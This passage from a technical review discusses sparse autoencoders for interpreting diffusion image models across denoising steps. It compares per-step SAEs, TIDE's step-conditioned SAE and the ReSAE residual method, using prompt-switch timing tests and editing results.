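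The timing differs for other concepts. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) found that the components linked to content such as nudity fade fastest, those linked to objects such as churches last longer, and those linked to styles such as Picasso's last longest. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) changes the prompt partway through denoising, for instance to make "a person" old, and checks whether the finished image shows the new concept. New concepts could be introduced at later steps in diffusion models than in rectified-flow models, a related family of generators, so a good step for editing one generator may be too late for another.

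SAE researchers have handled the steps in four ways:

- They train a separate SAE for each step. Each SAE fits its own step, but latent 9 in one SAE has no built-in connection to latent 9 in the next.
- They use one SAE at every step. Surkov and colleagues reused SAEs trained on a single step, while Cywiński and Deja pooled activations from all steps. *SharedSAE* (2026) goes further and uses one dictionary for several U-Net blocks as well. A latent keeps its decoder direction throughout, but the SAE has no information about the noise level except what the activation contains.
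- They use one SAE and give it the step as an extra input.
- They join the activations from several steps and train one SAE on the whole sequence, so that a single code describes the entire process at one image position.

### A separate SAE for each step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs on the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The SAEs covered three blocks and had 5,120 latents each.

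The labels for the latents came from pictures generated from 40,000 prompts. Image models named and outlined the objects in these pictures, and a latent received an object's name if its active area matched the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The outlines always came from the finished picture, even for latents from the first denoising step.

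They then used the latents to predict where each object in a new prompt would appear. At the first step, the bottleneck latents reached an average IoU of about 0.26. Two regions of equal size with that score share about 41 percent of their area. The clean image implied by the model's prediction showed nothing recognisable at this step, so the latents contained information about the layout before it was visible. But the paper gives no score for a guess that ignores the latents, such as a blob in the middle of the picture, and many objects are near the middle.

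Accuracy levelled off by the middle step, though the labels kept getting more specific. In one example, the predicted outline of a church included its doors and windows at the middle step but not at the last, probably because other latents represented those parts by then.

Tinaz and colleagues also tested when edits to the latents affect the picture. They divided generation into an early stage (the first 40 percent), a middle stage (the next 40 percent) and a final stage, and edited the bottleneck in one stage at a time. For layout, they added the decoder directions for an object in one quarter of the picture and subtracted them everywhere else. They tested ten objects in all four quarters, using a segmentation model to check whether the object's centre was in the chosen quarter. For style, they added the direction of one latent at every position, using latents for cartoons, beaches and paintings.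 They counted an edit as successful if it increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the words in the latent's label.

| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter (%) | Style edit successful (%) | Average gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance of style edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 69 | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35 | 93 | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23 | 78 | 0.006 | 0.114 |

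(The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style; these come from its table.)

Guessing would put an object in the right quarter 25 percent of the time, so the layout edits worked well only in the early stage. The early edits also used a strength setting ten times that of the middle ones, which could explain part of the difference. But the middle edits were strong enough to distort the pictures. In one, a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a book, while the large book that should have moved stayed in place. A stronger edit might have damaged the picture more without moving anything. Tinaz and colleagues think the early edits needed so much strength because skip connections and the generator's second run, without the prompt, both bypass the edit.

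The style results are harder to interpret. A change unrelated to style would increase the similarity about half the time, so 69 percent is a weak result. The average gain is more informative, and it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two. But the middle stage had an advantage, because Tinaz and colleagues looked at pictures to choose the style latents for the middle step. For the other steps, they took the latents with the most similar labels, which are lists of objects and may be a poor guide to style. The early edits could have failed because style is not yet changeable, or because the matched latents did not represent style. Changing the prompt to ask for a cartoon at each stage would help separate these explanations, since it doesn't depend on finding the right latent.

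### Giving the SAE the step number

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, avoid matching latents between SAEs by training one SAE per layer for all steps. They worked mainly with PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with 28 layers. Before encoding an activation x from step t, they adjust it:

x′ = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network produces the scale and shift. It starts from the weights PixArt itself uses to adapt to the noise level. For example, if activations at one step are twice as large as at another, a scale of −0.5 halves them, so the same latent can respond equally at both steps.

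On new images, this lowered the mean squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102 but hardly changed the cosine similarity (0.962 to 0.964). The benefit can be larger in other networks. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a small network's output from its input, on FLUX.1 Schnell. Without the step as an input, the transcoders for the text half of the model had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents.

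The default version of *TIDE* has 73,728 latents and a sparsity of 5 percent. If this means that 5 percent of the latents are active at each position, that is about 3,700, compared with 10 to 160 in the SAEs for SDXL Turbo. Having more active latents makes accurate reconstruction easier, but it makes attributing a concept to a few of them harder.

Huang and colleagues also generated images with the reconstructed activations in place of the originals. The default version of *TIDE* raised the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) from 7.30 to 7.45, while a plain SAE, without the step input, raised it to 7.93. But at the second-to-last layer, where they make their edits, the plain SAE did better, scoring 7.34 against 7.64 for *TIDE*. In two other generators, SDXL and FLUX dev, *TIDE* did slightly better than the plain SAE.

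Some of the latents were for beaks and shadows, and changing groups of latents removed Rococo decoration from a building or made a boy look older. These examples don't show when the latents act. The main evidence on timing is in the first version of the paper, where Huang and colleagues (2025) describe an abrupt change in the activations at the step when contours appear. They interpret this as a sign that generation moves from coarse structure to detail. That fits the other findings, but they observed the pattern in a plot and didn't test it by making a change at a known step.

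The training loss could also blur the timing, because one of its terms penalises differences between neighbouring steps. The paper doesn't specify exactly what this term compares, but if it applies to the latents, it discourages them from switching on suddenly.

### Training on what changes between steps

Yeung and colleagues train one SAE on whole denoising trajectories. They take activations from the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points, ten steps apart, so each position in the 8 × 8 grid supplies six vectors of 1,280 numbers. An SAE trained on these vectors joined end to end, the simplest input, would use much of its capacity to describe the same content repeatedly, because most of the content at one step carries over to the next.

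Their method, ReSAE, removes the predictable part first. After normalising the activations, they fit a linear prediction of each activation aᵢ from the previous one, with a separate matrix Wᵢ and bias bᵢ for each transition and image position. They then keep only the residual, the part that the prediction misses:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ · aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The predictions explain about 67 percent of the variance at the five later steps, compared with 57 percent when assuming that nothing changes. The SAE's input is the first activation followed by the five residuals, rescaled so that no step dominates.

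A decoder direction in this SAE has six parts, u₀ to u₅, which describe residuals rather than activations. To recover the latent's direction φᵢ at each step, Yeung and colleagues run the prediction forward:

φ₀ = u₀, and φᵢ = Wᵢ · φᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ

Suppose an activation is a single number, each step keeps 90 percent of the previous value, and a collar appears in the image at the second of four steps with strength 10. The raw trajectory is (0, 10, 9, 8.1), but the residuals are (0, 10, 0, 0) because the prediction matches the values after the second step. A latent can therefore represent the collar with a direction that is nonzero only at the second step. Mapping that direction back to raw activations gives (0, 10, 9, 8.1).

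No information is lost, since the raw trajectory can always be recomputed from the residuals. What changes is how training measures errors. Yeung and colleagues prove that ReSAE's reconstruction error equals

(a − â)ᵀ · M · (a − â), where M = Lᵀ · Σ⁻² · L

Here a is the whole normalised trajectory and â is its reconstruction. L is the matrix that turns a trajectory into its first activation and residuals (apart from the biases), and Σ contains the scale of each resulting number. An SAE trained on raw trajectories uses the same loss without L, so it counts the error at each step separately.

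In the collar example, with all scales set to 1, an SAE's reconstruction of the collar might be off by 1 at the second step and by the predictable 0.9 and 0.81 at the next two. The raw loss is the sum of all three squared errors, about 2.47, while ReSAE's loss is 1 because it counts only the first error. An isolated error of 1 at the second step adds 1 to the raw loss but 1.81 to ReSAE's, because it also makes the next residual wrong. ReSAE therefore favours a dictionary that describes new content accurately, even if it describes the activations as a whole less well.

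The reconstruction results match this prediction. ReSAE explains 0.31 of the variance in the residuals, compared with 0.18 for the SAE trained on raw trajectories. The raw SAE explains more of the variance in the raw activations, 0.58 compared with 0.47 for ReSAE. At the last transition, the raw SAE explains only 0.03 of the residual variance, while ReSAE explains 0.25.

Individual latents are also more specific in time in ReSAE than in the raw SAE. Yeung and colleagues measured how much each latent's direction changes at each transition beyond the linear prediction, and called the result its temporal profile. In 64 percent of ReSAE's latents, at least three-fifths of the squared profile falls on one transition, compared with 4 percent for the raw SAE. This measure uses the same predictions as ReSAE's training, which gives ReSAE an advantage. When they measured plain differences between steps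 instead, the figures were 59 percent for ReSAE and 37 percent for the raw SAE.

This method counts a latent as acting when its content enters the trajectory. Generation might depend on that content at every later step, but the profile wouldn't show this, because content that continues as predicted leaves no residual.

### Changing the prompt at a known step

A latent's profile can look convincing and still be wrong. One late latent in ReSAE seemed to represent necklaces. Its six strongest images all showed necklaces on display busts, and its heatmap covered the necklace most strongly near the end of denoising. But nobody knows when the generator added the necklace, so this example can't show that the profile is wrong. It is also an unusually clear case. Yeung and colleagues used a fixed rule to select eight late latents, and this was the only one whose top images shared an object.

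They therefore ran a test with a known answer, using 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench, such as one that turns a cat into a tiger. For each pair, they generated the original image, then restarted from the same noise four times, changing the prompt at step 9, 19, 29 or 39 of 50. Each of the 1,160 edited generations was identical to its original until the prompt changed, so they knew when the two began to differ.

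To estimate the step from the latents, they encode both generations, average each set of codes over the area of the edited object, and subtract one from the other. They take the five latents that changed most and add up their temporal profiles, giving more weight to latents that changed more. The estimate is the first transition where this sum reaches half of its maximum. For example, if the sums for the four possible transitions are 1, 6, 8 and 2, the estimate is the second transition, because it is the first with a sum of at least 4. This rule is not trained on the prompt switches.

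With ReSAE, the estimate was right in 60 percent of cases (95 percent interval, 57 to 63). The raw SAE assigned almost every change to the first transition and was right in 25 percent of cases, the same as guessing. As a control, Yeung and colleagues used the new prompt from the beginning, and ReSAE correctly placed the change at the first transition in 260 of 290 cases.

This test is stronger evidence than inspection because it can fail, and ReSAE failed in 40 percent of cases. The success rate also depends on the rule. Using the half-maximum of the summed profile gave the best result, 60 percent. Using the highest point instead gave 54 percent, and measuring the profiles by plain differences gave 46 percent. The version that Yeung and colleagues had specified in advance, which chose and weighted the five latents with a trained classifier, was right in only 36 percent of cases, though all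 of these results are above chance.

They also trained linear classifiers to recover the step from the change in the code, and compared four SAE designs:

| Design | Accuracy, all latents | Accuracy, five latents | Variance explained, raw activations | Variance explained, residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| One SAE on raw trajectories | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
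| Separate SAEs on each step's residuals | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| One SAE shared by all steps | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Earlier prompt changes alter the picture more, so the size of the alteration is a clue to when the prompt changed. When Yeung and colleagues removed this clue by scaling every change to the same length, ReSAE's accuracy with all latents rose to 0.54 and the raw SAE's fell to 0.27, close to chance.

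The separate SAEs did best with all latents, which makes sense because each of their latents belongs to a known step. They should be able to do much better than 0.63, because the two generations are identical until the prompt changes, so the first step where their codes differ gives the answer almost directly. The linear classifier evidently couldn't use this rule. The same applies to the unencoded activations, where the classifier reached 0.60 after scaling. Yeung and colleagues conclude that ReSAE's code keeps most of the timing information in the activations, but 0.60 measures only what this classifier could extract from them.

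Comparing activations directly is therefore a simpler way to find when a change happens than using ReSAE. ReSAE's advantage is that each latent covers the whole denoising process, so researchers can attribute the change to particular latents without matching them across separate SAEs.

Yeung and colleagues repeated the test on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from class labels rather than text prompts. They changed the label at one of three steps and compared ReSAE with an SAE modelled on *TIDE*. With five latents, accuracy was 62 percent for ReSAE and 54 percent for the *TIDE*-style SAE, compared with 33 percent for guessing. With all latents, accuracy was 80 percent for ReSAE and 51 percent for the *TIDE*-style SAE.

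Here too, a classifier that received only the size of the change was right in 90 percent of cases for the *TIDE*-style SAE and about 85 percent for ReSAE, better than any classifier that received the latents. When classifiers received five latents with the size removed, they were about equally accurate for the two SAEs. The *TIDE*-style SAE also had only 10 active latents per step, so the comparison is weak evidence about the much denser version that Huang and colleagues trained.

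### Why timing does not identify the concept

The temporal profiles record only when a change happens. If one prompt change turns a cat into a tiger at step 19 and another turns a photograph into pixel art at the same step, a perfect method would return the same result for both.

Yeung and colleagues also tested whether five of the latents involved could identify the type of edit, using RIEBench's nine categories. They measured the result with AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to an edit from the right category than to one from another category, where guessing gives 0.5. ReSAE scored 0.513, the raw SAE 0.547 and the unencoded activations 0.570. The low SAE scores show that latents that help locate a change can carry almost no information about its type. They don't rule out latents for specific objects, because the categories are broad, and changing a cat into a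 tiger may involve quite different latents from changing a bunny into a pig.

A change in a latent also does not always visibly affect the image. The 90th-percentile LPIPS distance within the edited area was 0.63 when the prompt changed at step 9 and 0.04 when it changed at step 39. ReSAE could often detect these late changes in the activations, although most of them were barely visible in the image.

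Better timing also didn't lead to clearly better edits. Yeung and colleagues steered images towards a new prompt by adding the full difference between the two codes, then compared methods at the same LPIPS distance from the original. At a distance of 0.25, ReSAE increased the CLIP similarity to the new prompt by 0.337, compared with 0.319 for adding the difference in activations without an SAE. Separate SAEs for each step, with a similar number of active latents, increased it by 0.365 and 0.387. The uncertainty was large enough that these methods could be equally good. ReSAE was clearly better only than the SAE shared by all steps, which increased the similarity by 0.204.

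These edits move many latents at all steps, so they don't test whether any one latent acts when its profile peaks. To test that, researchers could add a single latent's direction only around that peak, then repeat the edit with the same strength at other steps. If a latent for necklaces acts late, the late edit should add a necklace more reliably than an early one. Researchers would also need to repeat the test on many portraits and check for other changes, because a latent that adds a necklace at the expected time might also add the display bust.
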